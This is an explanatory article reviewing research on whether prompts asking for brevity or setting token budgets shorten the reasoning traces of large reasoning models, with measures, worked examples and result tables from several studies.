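# Whether prompts that ask for brevity shorten the reasoning of large reasoning models

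## What a length instruction is and how its effect is measured

A length instruction is wording in a prompt that asks a language model to reason briefly or stay within a limit, such as "be concise" or "use at most 500 tokens". People add these instructions mainly to save money and time with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Researchers have used several different measures of whether the instructions work, and the answer depends on the measure.

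### Tokens, reasoning models and the cost of long reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a user counted three tokens in the prompt "Say hello world" and four in the reply "Hello, world!". The model produces tokens one at a time, and each requires another round of computation, so longer text costs more and takes longer to produce.

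A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Earlier models wrote one when the prompt told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write one without being told, because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. These models write one even for trivial questions. In *Stop Overthinking*, a survey of ways to make reasoning more efficient, Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) asked two models which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to answer correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 took 42. In the forum thread, the model wrote 192 tokens of reasoning before its four-token greeting.

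According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show users these tokens but bills them at the same rate as the answer. The guide's sample usage record has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed $50 per million output tokens for the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At that rate, the sample output would cost about 5.9 cents, including 5.1 cents for reasoning, and 20,000 reasoning tokens would cost $1.

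Longer outputs also take more time to generate. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) timed GPT-4o, an older model without trained reasoning, on school arithmetic problems. It averaged 4.2 seconds when it wrote about 205 tokens and 1.0 second when it wrote about 44.

### The reasoning trace and the visible answer

The output of a reasoning model has two parts. Suppose a shop sells three pens for £2 and a user asks what twelve pens cost. A model might write this:

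| Part of the output | Text |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so the total is 4 × 2 = 8. Let me check: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8. The price is £8. |
| Visible answer | Twelve pens cost £8. |

Special markers in the output show where the trace starts and stops. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models follow instructions while they reason, treats everything between the markers as the trace and everything after it as the main response. The two need separate counts because "be concise" could remove the check from the trace, cut the answer down to "£8", or do both, and a count of total output tokens would not show which had happened. In this example, as in OpenAI's usage record, most of the tokens are in the trace, so shortening only the answer would save few tokens.

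In one example, Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words and asked it for 10 + 5. The visible answer, "15", was correct and short, but the reasoning trace broke the limit with its opening words, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words".

The trace and the answer also share a token limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models 32,000 tokens per programming problem for both. On some combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts used up the limit while still reasoning and so contained no program. A shorter trace can therefore leave room for the answer as well as save money.

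### Three kinds of length instruction

A general brevity request sets no numerical limit on length. The simplest is "Be concise". Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested a longer one: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." With no limit to check against, researchers can only measure whether a trace is shorter than it would have been without the request.

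A length instruction can limit each reasoning step without limiting the number of steps, so a trace could obey it at every step and still run to thousands of tokens. Xu and colleagues' prompt tells the model to think step by step but to keep a minimal draft of each step, "with 5 words at most". Their example answer to a problem about lollipops is little more than "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". They describe the five-word limit as a guideline and did not enforce it.

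Some length instructions set a numeric budget for the whole trace. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) used the template "Use at most k words", with k from 1 to 100, and versions that limit letters, tokens or steps. Carlon and colleagues told the reasoning model Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens for its reasoning.

Real prompts often mix these. Carlon and colleagues use a main prompt that combines a number with instructions to choose a strategy that suits the budget and to stop reasoning once the model has enough evidence. If traces get shorter under that prompt, either the number or the surrounding words could be the cause. So they also tested the number alone, the surrounding words without a number, and a meaningless "control number" with an instruction not to treat it as a budget.

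All of these are only text for the model to read. They differ from a provider's effort setting, which the model was trained to respond to, and from an enforced cut-off, where software ends the trace.

### Four questions, four measures

A length instruction can be judged by whether the average trace gets shorter, whether traces stay under the stated limit, whether trace length changes when the limit changes, or whether the answers are still right. A prompt can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

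For average length, the measure is relative shortening, taken on the same model and the same questions:

shortening = (average length without the instruction − average length with it) / average length without it

The measured effect of a length instruction depends on the choice of average. The bill depends on the ordinary mean, which a few very long traces can dominate. The median and the geometric mean (the average taken on logarithms) describe the typical trace better. Carlon and colleagues report a 12–17% shortening in the geometric mean, and they note that this is not the same as using 12–17% fewer tokens. Token counts also depend on how each model family splits text, so comparisons are safest within one model.

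For the limit, the usual measure is the compliance rate:

compliance rate = number of traces no longer than the limit / number of all traces

This treats a miss by one token and a miss by ten thousand alike. The size of the miss needs a separate figure, which Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, calls the adherence error:

adherence error = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

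A positive error means the model used more tokens than requested. On school arithmetic, Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning under 256 tokens and it used 433 on average, an error of +0.69. It used 735 when asked for 1,024, an error of −0.28. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B used 479 tokens when asked for 512, an error of only −0.06, but it used 397 when asked for 256 and 565 when asked for 1,024. An error near zero at a single budget may only mean that the budget was close to the length the model would have written anyway.

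To find out whether length follows the number, one has to vary the number and hold the question fixed. Carlon and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log(length) = a + b × log(budget)

The slope b measures how closely the trace length tracks the budget. At a slope of 1, doubling the budget doubles the trace length. At 0.5, quadrupling the budget doubles it, and at 0 the length does not change with the budget. Logarithms are useful here because the budgets vary by a large factor, in this case 32.

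Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, also measured with and without the instruction. Enough questions and repeated runs are needed to separate an effect from chance. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% when asked for 256 tokens and 89.3% when asked for 1,024, a gap he attributes to noise between runs. He did not test the model without a budget, so his results show how far it missed each budget but not how much the instruction shortened its reasoning.

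### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A model answers five questions with no length instruction and then again under each of three budgets. Each entry for a single question is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace.

| | No instruction | "At most 500" | "At most 2,000" | "At most 8,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 400 | 340 | 350 | 340 |
| Question 2 | 800 | 680 | 670 | 690 |
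| Question 3 | 1,200 | 1,020 | 1,010 | 1,020 |
| Question 4 | 2,600 | 2,210 | 2,220 | 2,200 |
| Question 5 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 4,250 | 4,250 |
| Mean length | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Shortening | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Adherence error of the mean | – | +2.40 | −0.15 | −0.79 |
| Traces within the limit | – | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Traces within that limit with no instruction | – | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

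The prompt shortens this model's reasoning by 15%, but the budget stated in the prompt has no visible effect. Mean reasoning length stays the same when the budget grows sixteenfold, and the slope of length against budget, calculated for each question and then averaged, is about 0.001.

A model can comply fully with an "at most" instruction and still have a slope below 1. Suppose a model with the same natural lengths writes its usual trace when the trace fits the budget and otherwise stops exactly at the limit. On question 1, its usual 400 tokens fit every budget, so the slope would be 0. On question 5, it would write 500, then 2,000, then 5,000 tokens, for a slope of 0.83. The average over the five questions would be 0.38. A slope well under 1 therefore does not prove noncompliance when many of the budgets are loose, but a slope near 0 is hard to reconcile with compliance if the tightest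 budget is far below the natural length. A high slope does not prove compliance either, since a model that always wrote exactly twice the stated number would have a slope of 1 and a compliance rate of zero.

The invented case is close to what Carlon and colleagues measured. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the median trace of Qwen3-14B was about 4,490 tokens with no length instruction and still about 3,740 with a limit of 512. The slope across all four budgets was 0.012 on GPQA Diamond and 0.018 on a 500-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a broader test.

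### Why compliance needs a comparison without the instruction

In the invented table, compliance rises from 20% to 100% as the budget loosens, but the prompt causes none of this rise, because the traces that fit each limit would have fitted it without any instruction. A compliance rate on its own therefore partly measures how loose a limit the experimenter chose.

The data from Carlon and colleagues have the same shape. These are the shares of Qwen3-14B traces on GPQA Diamond that fell within each limit:

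| Limit in tokens | Model told the limit | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 2,048 | 29.6% | 23.2% |
| 8,192 | 90.6% | 81.3% |
| 16,384 | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The middle column shows that the model usually exceeds the two tighter limits and stays within the two looser ones, but the column beside it shows that most of this pattern also appears without a length instruction. The uninstructed figures come from a separate, smaller set of runs, with one run per question instead of three, so differences of about a point are not meaningful.

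A better controlled comparison from the same work used 500 MMLU-Pro questions, each run eight times under every instruction. With no instruction, 72.1% of runs finished their reasoning within 2,048 tokens. When the prompt stated that limit, 77.1% did. For a limit of 512 tokens, the share was 20.3% without the instruction and 25.0% with it. The difference, about five percentage points at each limit, is the useful measure, because 77.1% alone would make the instruction look far more effective.

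Some researchers compare how often a model meets a length limit with how often it would do so without the instruction. Kwon and colleagues first ran each model without instructions, then set the word limit at the 20th percentile of its own trace lengths, separately for each source of questions. One trace in five would meet that limit without the instruction, so they read a compliance rate of 20% as a sign that the model ignored it. Twist and colleagues used the same limit of 8,000 tokens for every model and compared how many traces exceeded it with and without the request. For OLMo3-7B, the request reduced the share from 36% to 22%. Most of the other models changed much less, and one, OpenReason-7B, exceeded the limit more often.

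## Where brevity prompts came from and what they did in earlier models

The best-known brevity prompts date from 2024 and early 2025. Their designers tested them mostly on models not trained for long reasoning. These models write any chain of thought in the visible response, so "length" in these experiments means the reasoning and the final answer together.

Brevity prompts were a response to a practice that began in 2022, when researchers found that language models solve more problems if they write out their steps first. A prompt could get a model to do this by asking for steps or by including a few worked examples, but the answers became longer. Prompt writers commonly encouraged models to spell out every step. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, saw only anecdotal support for this, so they ran an experiment.

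### "Be concise" and a shorter worked example

Renze and Guven compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with a concise one on multiple-choice questions. Both told the model to think step by step, and both included one worked example, which asks for the capital of the state that is home to Johns Hopkins University. The concise prompt differed in two ways. Its instructions ended with "Be concise", and its worked example had a shorter solution:

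| Prompt | Reasoning in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The university is in Baltimore. Baltimore is in Maryland. Maryland's capital is Annapolis. So the capital in question is Annapolis. The answer is B. |
| Concise | The university is in Baltimore, Maryland. Maryland's capital is Annapolis. |

They gave both prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. The test had 1,000 questions, 100 from each of ten sets in subjects such as science, medicine, law, logic and mathematics. The concise prompt shortened GPT-3.5's answers by 47.62% and GPT-4's by 49.77%, with reductions in every subject.

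Average accuracy fell by 2.95% for GPT-3.5 and rose by 0.25% for GPT-4, but neither change was statistically significant. On the two mathematics sets, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69%. GPT-4 had no significant loss in any subject, but its median score was already perfect, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

The concise prompt reduced cost by less than it reduced length. For 1,000 questions, the GPT-4 bill fell 23.49%, from $26.90 to $20.58. Output halved, from about 175 tokens per answer to 88 (estimated from the output costs and the price at the time), but $16.37 of the original bill was for input, which includes the question, the instructions and the worked example. Output makes up a much larger share of the bill for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per question, so the same percentage cut in output would reduce that bill by a larger percentage.

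Renze and Guven added the words "Be concise" and used a shorter example at the same time, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Someone who adds only the words to a prompt is making just one of those changes.

### Word limits

*Concise Thoughts* (Nayab, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with an explicit word limit. The prompt combines the question, a request to reason ("Let's think a bit step by step") and the limit ("and limit the answer length to 45 words"). It needs no worked example.

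One of their test questions was how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire. Without the 45-word limit, the model explained the conversion to inches and the division in full sentences, using 67 words and 17.64 seconds. With the limit, it wrote the same two calculations as a numbered list in 34 words and 11.65 seconds. Both answers were correct.

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and two similar sets. Most later work on brevity prompts also uses GSM8K. For Llama2-70b, a large open model from Meta, a 100-word limit shortened the average GSM8K answer from 99 words to 71 and raised accuracy from 36.01% to 41.07%. A 30-word limit raised Llama 2's accuracy by 4.41% on average across the three sets.

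The 100-word limit was about equal to the model's average answer length without a limit, so many answers would have met it anyway. The gain in accuracy is also hard to explain. In one example, the longer answer set the problem up correctly but got the final calculation wrong, while the shorter answers got it right. A single example does not show that shorter reasoning caused the improvement. Two smaller models, Falcon-7b and Vicuna-13b, lost accuracy under a word limit, and Nayab and colleagues concluded that the method depends heavily on the model and the task.

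They also proposed scores that combine correctness with length. The strictest counts an answer only if it is correct and has at most k words. A softer version gives a correct answer that is too long partial credit:

credit = e^((k − length) / α)

Here α sets the tolerance. With a limit of 45 words and α = 10, a correct 55-word answer gets e^(−1), or about 0.37 points, and a correct 34-word answer gets a full point. A third score also penalises a model whose answer lengths vary widely, since this makes response times hard to predict. The 30-word limit improved these scores for Llama 2 by 9% to 10%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the scores reward short answers as well as correct ones.

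### TALE: a budget that the model estimates

A fixed limit may be generous for an easy question and too tight for a hard one. TALE, a method from December 2024 whose name stands for token-budget-aware LLM reasoning, tries to fit the limit to the question. It uses two prompts, which Sui and colleagues reproduce in their survey:

1. The model reads the question and has to "estimate the minimum number of tokens" that a complete and accurate response would need. It replies with a number in a fixed format, such as "Budget: 12".
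2. The model receives the question again with the instruction to think step by step and "use less than" that number of tokens.

The TALE paper reported that this cut output by about two-thirds on average, with a small loss of accuracy. It also found that a very low budget can shorten output less than a moderate one. In one example, a model used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10.

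Xu and colleagues objected that TALE needs an extra call to the model to make its estimate, which adds delay. They also objected that it assumes the model can judge how hard a question is before working on it, which is doubtful for problems where the solver has to backtrack or look something up.

### Chain of Draft

Xu and colleagues' own prompt, Chain of Draft, asks the model to keep each step to five words, but a hard problem can have more steps than an easy one. Before each question, the model also saw worked examples that they had written by hand in this terse style. The comparison prompt had ordinary worked examples in full sentences.

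They tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on arithmetic, common sense and simple logic. On GSM8K, they also ran both prompts without any worked examples:

| GSM8K test | Ordinary tokens | Chain of Draft tokens | Ordinary accuracy | Chain of Draft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 205 | 44 | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 190 | 40 | 95.8% | 91.4% |
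| GPT-4o, no examples | 278 | 76 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 249 | 74 | 90.4% | 65.5% |

With examples, both models wrote almost 80% fewer tokens and lost a little over four percentage points of accuracy, which roughly doubled their wrong answers. Without examples, the answers were still more than 70% shorter, but accuracy fell much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.9% with no reasoning, so its 74 tokens of terse reasoning added only 3.6 points. A person who copies the five-word instruction into a chat without examples is using this weaker version of the prompt.

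Chain of Draft did better outside arithmetic. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% with either prompt, and Chain of Draft cut their output by 68% and 86%, respectively. On questions about sports, Chain of Draft raised accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

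The sports questions are also the source of the best-known claim about Chain of Draft, that it can use as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens. On these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 189.4 tokens to 14.3, a 92% reduction, while GPT-4o went from 28.7 to 15.0, a 48% reduction. The reductions differ mostly because Claude wrote much more than GPT-4o under the ordinary prompt.

Small models lost more accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested four with about three billion parameters or fewer, and all four wrote less and scored lower on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B's output fell from 195 tokens to 98, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. The accuracy of Zoom's own 2.3-billion-parameter model fell from 77.7% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models, like larger models prompted without examples, did worse because they had seen few terse drafts in their training data. They suggest training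 on such drafts but did not try it.

### The 2025 re-test

Each of these methods was tested by its own designers, on different models and against different prompts. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them in the same test: "Be concise", a 100-word limit in Nayab and colleagues' wording, and TALE's estimated budget. The test used no worked examples and covered five small open models, three general-purpose (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B) and two specialised in mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B).

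Munkhbat and colleagues also wrote four prompts of their own, tuned on a smaller Llama model. Two of these are in the table. The compact-wording prompt asks for fewer words and "more compact expressions". The most insistent prompt asks for as few words as possible and warns repeatedly against extra words, repetition and introductory remarks. All changes are relative to a default step-by-step prompt and averaged over the five models. MATH is a harder set of problems than GSM8K.

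| Prompt | GSM8K length | GSM8K accuracy | MATH length | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | −11.5% | −0.1% | −7.3% | +2.7% |
| 100-word limit | −32.2% | −10.1% | −29.2% | −11.9% |
| TALE's estimated budget | +21.4% | −20.2% | +32.7% | −19.3% |
| Compact wording | −22.9% | −1.7% | −14.7% | +1.6% |
| Most insistent prompt | −51.2% | −38.7% | −54.1% | −36.1% |

"Be concise" was nearly harmless, but it shortened answers by only about a tenth, compared with nearly a half in Renze and Guven's measurements. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models differ, but the lack of a worked example probably explains part of the difference. In the same work, Munkhbat and colleagues found that eight concise worked examples reliably produced shorter answers. With human-written examples, a single attempt was shorter on average than the shortest correct solution from 256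 ordinary attempts.

The averages combine two very different reactions. These are the GSM8K results for the 100-word limit, model by model:

| Model | Default tokens | Tokens with limit | Default accuracy | Accuracy with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 220 | 130 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 130 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 301 | 69 | 84.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 306 | 298 | 82.8% | 81.7% |
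| DeepSeekMath-7B | 182 | 173 | 80.4% | 77.4% |

The three general-purpose models shortened their answers by 51% on average and lost about 15% of their accuracy. The two mathematics models shortened theirs by 3% and 5%. Only Gemma-2-2B, at 35%, came close to the five-model average of 32.2%. The 100-word limit is around 130 tokens, at the usual rate of about 1.3 tokens per English word. Qwen2.5-3B therefore cut far more than the prompt required, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote more than twice the limit.

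The most insistent prompt also had little effect on the mathematics models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote 297 tokens under it on GSM8K, against 306 by default. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, averaged only 7.7 tokens, with an accuracy of 14.5%, which suggests that it mostly answered without reasoning.

The mathematics models could write shorter solutions. When Munkhbat and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question from DeepSeekMath-7B, 8.37% were both correct and less than half the usual length. Brevity prompts did not make such solutions more common. Munkhbat and colleagues suggest that specialised training makes a model less responsive to these prompts, but they did not test that explanation.

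Some of the 10.1% accuracy loss under the 100-word limit could come from answers in an unexpected format, because software extracted each model's final answer from its text. "Be concise" was added to the default prompt, which included an instruction to finish with "The answer is". The word-limit prompt replaced the default and lacked that instruction.

TALE depends on a model that can produce a sensible budget estimate on request, and these small models apparently could not. TALE's poor result may also have come from this, rather than from tight budgets. Munkhbat and colleagues capped each GSM8K output at 512 tokens, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 610 tokens with TALE, so the figure must include both of TALE's stages. That is almost exactly twice the model's usual 306 tokens. DeepSeekMath-7B also slightly more than doubled its usual length, as one would expect if these models solved the problem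 when asked for an estimate and then solved it again. Qwen2.5-3B used only 30 tokens across both stages and answered 22.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.4% by default.

### Why the results may not carry over to reasoning models

GPT-4 wrote a single text, so the instruction "Be concise" applied to all of it. A reasoning model also writes a reasoning trace before its visible answer, and it could satisfy the instruction by shortening the answer alone. Worked examples have a similar problem. A terse example showed older models the kind of text they were about to write, but for a reasoning model it resembles the visible answer and may give little guidance about the trace.

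The older outputs were also far shorter. With ordinary prompts, average lengths in the GPT-4o, Claude and re-test experiments ran from about 30 to 600 tokens, while Qwen3-14B's median trace on graduate-level science questions was about 4,490. Much of the excess in a short chain of thought is wording. In an example from Munkhbat and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was asked about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. It stated what it needed to calculate, repeated the facts under three numbered headings and then added 2 and 1. A brevity prompt can remove most of that wording without removing a step. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated checks and loops of trial and error in long traces. A model has to do fewer of these to shorten a trace substantially, and it may not be able to identify in advance which ones it can skip.

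Reasoning models are also trained differently. Reinforcement learning for correct answers has taught them to use more tokens when that helps, but it does not necessarily teach them to write less on request. The mathematics models in the re-test also had specialised training, and they barely reacted to any of the prompts. This is weak evidence that specialised training can make models less responsive to such prompts, since there were only two of these models and neither writes long traces.

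Ordinary models can adjust the length of their answers to a numerical limit in the prompt. In *From Long to Short* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 MATH problems under three limits on the number of steps, and its answers grew longer as the limit loosened. Carlon and colleagues found almost no such effect in Qwen3-14B.

Short outputs may also hurt reasoning models more than ordinary ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compares Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. Phi-4 scored 78.92% on basic mathematics with about 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,066 tokens, and its score fell to 53.48% when its output was limited to 1,024 tokens. Because the test restricted output length instead of asking for brevity, it shows how much the model relied on long output, but not whether a prompt would have shortened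 it.

Direct trials on reasoning models have been less encouraging than the original results. *SEER* (2025) reports that a conciseness prompt generally produced small and inconsistent shortening. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost much of its accuracy on hard problems with TALE and Chain of Draft prompts.

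## What happens when a reasoning model is asked to be brief

Most reasoning models write shorter traces when a prompt asks for brevity, but the reduction ranges from almost nothing to about three quarters. Much of the evidence comes from papers that propose another way to shorten reasoning, such as further training, and use a brevity prompt as the baseline. These researchers have little reason to look for the best prompt, since a weak baseline makes their own method look better. The code-generation experiment by Twist and colleagues is an exception, because they were not proposing a new method.

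### A conciseness prompt on short programs

*SEER* proposes training a model on its own shortest correct traces. It first tries a system message on seven open models: "Please provide your reasoning as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps."

The models wrote short Python programs for two problem sets, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP-Sanitized (378), and software ran each program against test cases. Four of the models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Lengths are average tokens in the reasoning trace alone, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

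| Model | Default length, HumanEval | Default length, MBPP | Shortening, HumanEval | Shortening, MBPP | Accuracy change, HumanEval | Accuracy change, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,640 | 2,568 | 15.9% | 0.2% | +2.44 | −1.85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,839 | 2,459 | 9.8% | 20.9% | +0.61 | −5.55 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,282 | 2,078 | 11.9% | 6.1% | +1.82 | −1.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,136 | 2,333 | 16.8% | 19.0% | +1.83 | +1.58 |
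| QwQ-32B | 2,363 | 1,929 | 5.4% | 7.8% | 0.00 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,604 | 3,663 | 30.9% | 30.5% | +3.05 | +3.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 481 | 470 | 50.5% | 48.7% | +4.88 | −2.64 |

Every average fell, typically by about 16%. Accuracy held or rose for all seven models on HumanEval but fell for four of them on MBPP. Most of these changes were small. The largest gain was eight problems, by gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval, and the same model lost ten on MBPP. Across both sets, the seven models had a net gain of four solved problems in 3,794 attempts.

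Some of the gains may come from traces that would otherwise have hit the token limit. Each attempt was limited to 16,384 tokens, and without the prompt Qwen3-8B reached that limit on 11 HumanEval problems and 43 MBPP problems. Across all the models in *SEER*'s default tests, most traces that reached the limit were stuck in loops. With the prompt, Qwen3-8B solved five more HumanEval problems and 14 more MBPP problems, so avoiding some of these loops could account for the whole improvement.

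The model with the shortest traces, gpt-oss-20b, also shortened them the most. *SEER* suggests this is because gpt-oss-20b has a built-in control for reasoning length, which most of the other models lack. A model trained to reason at several lengths may also respond better to a request in ordinary words. This explanation rests largely on one model, although Qwen3-8B, which came second, has a built-in way to switch reasoning off.

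The amount of unnecessary text in a trace does not explain the difference. By a rough estimate, gpt-oss-20b's traces had the smallest share of it. When GPT-4o removed repetition and unneeded steps from finished traces, it kept around 30% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens and about 10% or less of the other models' tokens.

The same prompt also served as a baseline for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four other tasks:

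| Task | Default tokens | Tokens with prompt | Default accuracy | Accuracy with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in code | 1,836 | 1,198 (−34.8%) | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| Matching code to a search query | 472 | 398 (−15.7%) | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| Solving maths problems in Python | 1,456 | 1,236 (−15.1%) | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| APPS, a varied set of programming problems | 10,953 | 10,555 (−3.6%) | 30.8% | 31.7% |

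The shortening varies almost tenfold across the four rows, even though the model, the prompt and the token limit are the same in each. The prompt shortened the traces by the smallest percentage on APPS, where they were by far the longest and a user would have the most to save.

### Five prompt styles and a 32,000-token allowance

Twist and colleagues tested seven open models: Qwen3 in three sizes (8B, 14B and 32B), Llama-R1-8B (the distilled Llama model tested in *SEER*), OLMo3-7B, and NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B and CodeReason-7B. They used 3,789 tasks from six benchmark settings. EvalPlus tasks require short functions, BigCodeBench tasks require practical programs that use software libraries, and LiveCodeBench and CodeContests tasks require solutions to competition problems. In the other two settings, both from CRUXEval, the model predicts an input or an output of a short function, so its answer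 is only a few tokens long.

Each model attempted every task once under each of five prompt styles:

| Style | What the prompt adds to the task |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing |
| Concise | Keep the reasoning brief and make sure to give a final answer |
| Token budget | Use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens before answering |
| Aspects | Avoid step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices |
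| Plan-and-Solve | Make a plan and then carry it out, with no limit on length |

The main measures were accuracy and overflow, which is the share of attempts that used all 32,000 tokens without finishing the reasoning trace. The averages below weight the six settings equally, so the 165 CodeContests problems count as much as the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks.

Qwen3-8B had the best result. The aspects prompt reduced its overflow from 21.4% to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. OLMo3-7B also overflowed less when the prompt asked for brevity. The models that overflowed most by default were harder to change. Even with the best prompt for each, Llama-R1-8B overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%.

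All four added instructions increased OpenReason-7B's average overflow, including the two that simply asked for brevity and the one that set a limit. On the harder programming tasks, however, shorter or more structured reasoning could still reduce its overflow.

Overflow differs from ordinary long reasoning. In the default runs, a repeating loop appeared in 94% of the overflowed traces but in almost none of the traces that ran past 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer. A prompt that prevents loops can therefore reduce overflow sharply while having much less effect on normal traces. Consistent with this, the most accurate prompt style reduced average output only modestly, if at all, for most models.

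The experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. *SEER* notes that looping is especially common under this setting, so a user who runs the same models with some randomness may see fewer loops and gain less from the prompt.

Qwen3-32B rarely overflowed by default, so a shorter trace could help it only a little. The concise and aspects prompts lowered its accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points. Twist and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 25 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 30 points lower on CodeContests, and the three Qwen models averaged 34 points lower on the two CRUXEval settings. If the remaining two settings showed no difference, the average loss would be about 20 points, only slightly more than the loss from the two brevity prompts. The prompts may have led the model to skip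 most of its useful reasoning, although a problem with its answer format could produce a similar drop.

Qwen3-32B largely kept its accuracy under the 8,000-token budget, perhaps because stating the limit did little to shorten most models' reasoning. Plan-and-Solve had no consistent effect on overflow or accuracy. Software that forced the model to start its answer after a set number of tokens controlled the length of reasoning more directly than any of the prompts did.

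Twist and colleagues kept their prompts simple and tested only fairly small open models on single-turn tasks. A prompt written for one model might do better, and larger models might respond differently.

### Chain of Draft on mathematics

Several later papers tried Chain of Draft, the prompt with a five-word limit on each step, on reasoning models. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, used it as a baseline for a training method. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K's school arithmetic to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American competition. These are the results for the 7B model, with lengths that count all generated tokens:

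| Test | Default tokens | Chain of Draft tokens | Tokens saved | Shortening | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,677 | 416 | 1,261 | 75% | −3.5 |
| MATH-500 | 4,223 | 2,778 | 1,445 | 34% | −2.1 |
| Minerva-Math | 5,926 | 2,733 | 3,193 | 54% | −0.4 |
| AMC23 | 6,966 | 4,880 | 2,086 | 30% | −0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 8,789 | 7,200 | 1,589 | 18% | −2.2 |
| AIME24 | 13,411 | 12,029 | 1,382 | 10% | −2.9 |

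Chain of Draft saved about as many tokens on AIME24 as on GSM8K, although the percentage saving was much smaller on the harder problems. The pattern is clearer in the smaller model. Its average default length ranged from 2,457 tokens on GSM8K to 16,355 on AIME24, yet the prompt saved between 701 and 1,110 tokens on every test. The prompt seems to have removed a roughly fixed amount of text, however long the trace was.

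Hong and colleagues report an average shortening of 37% for the 7B model, weighting each test's percentage equally. Someone who ran the same number of questions from each test would use only 27% fewer tokens, because most of the tokens go to the tests with the smallest percentage cuts. For the 1.5B model, the average shortening is 15% and the reduction in tokens is 10%.

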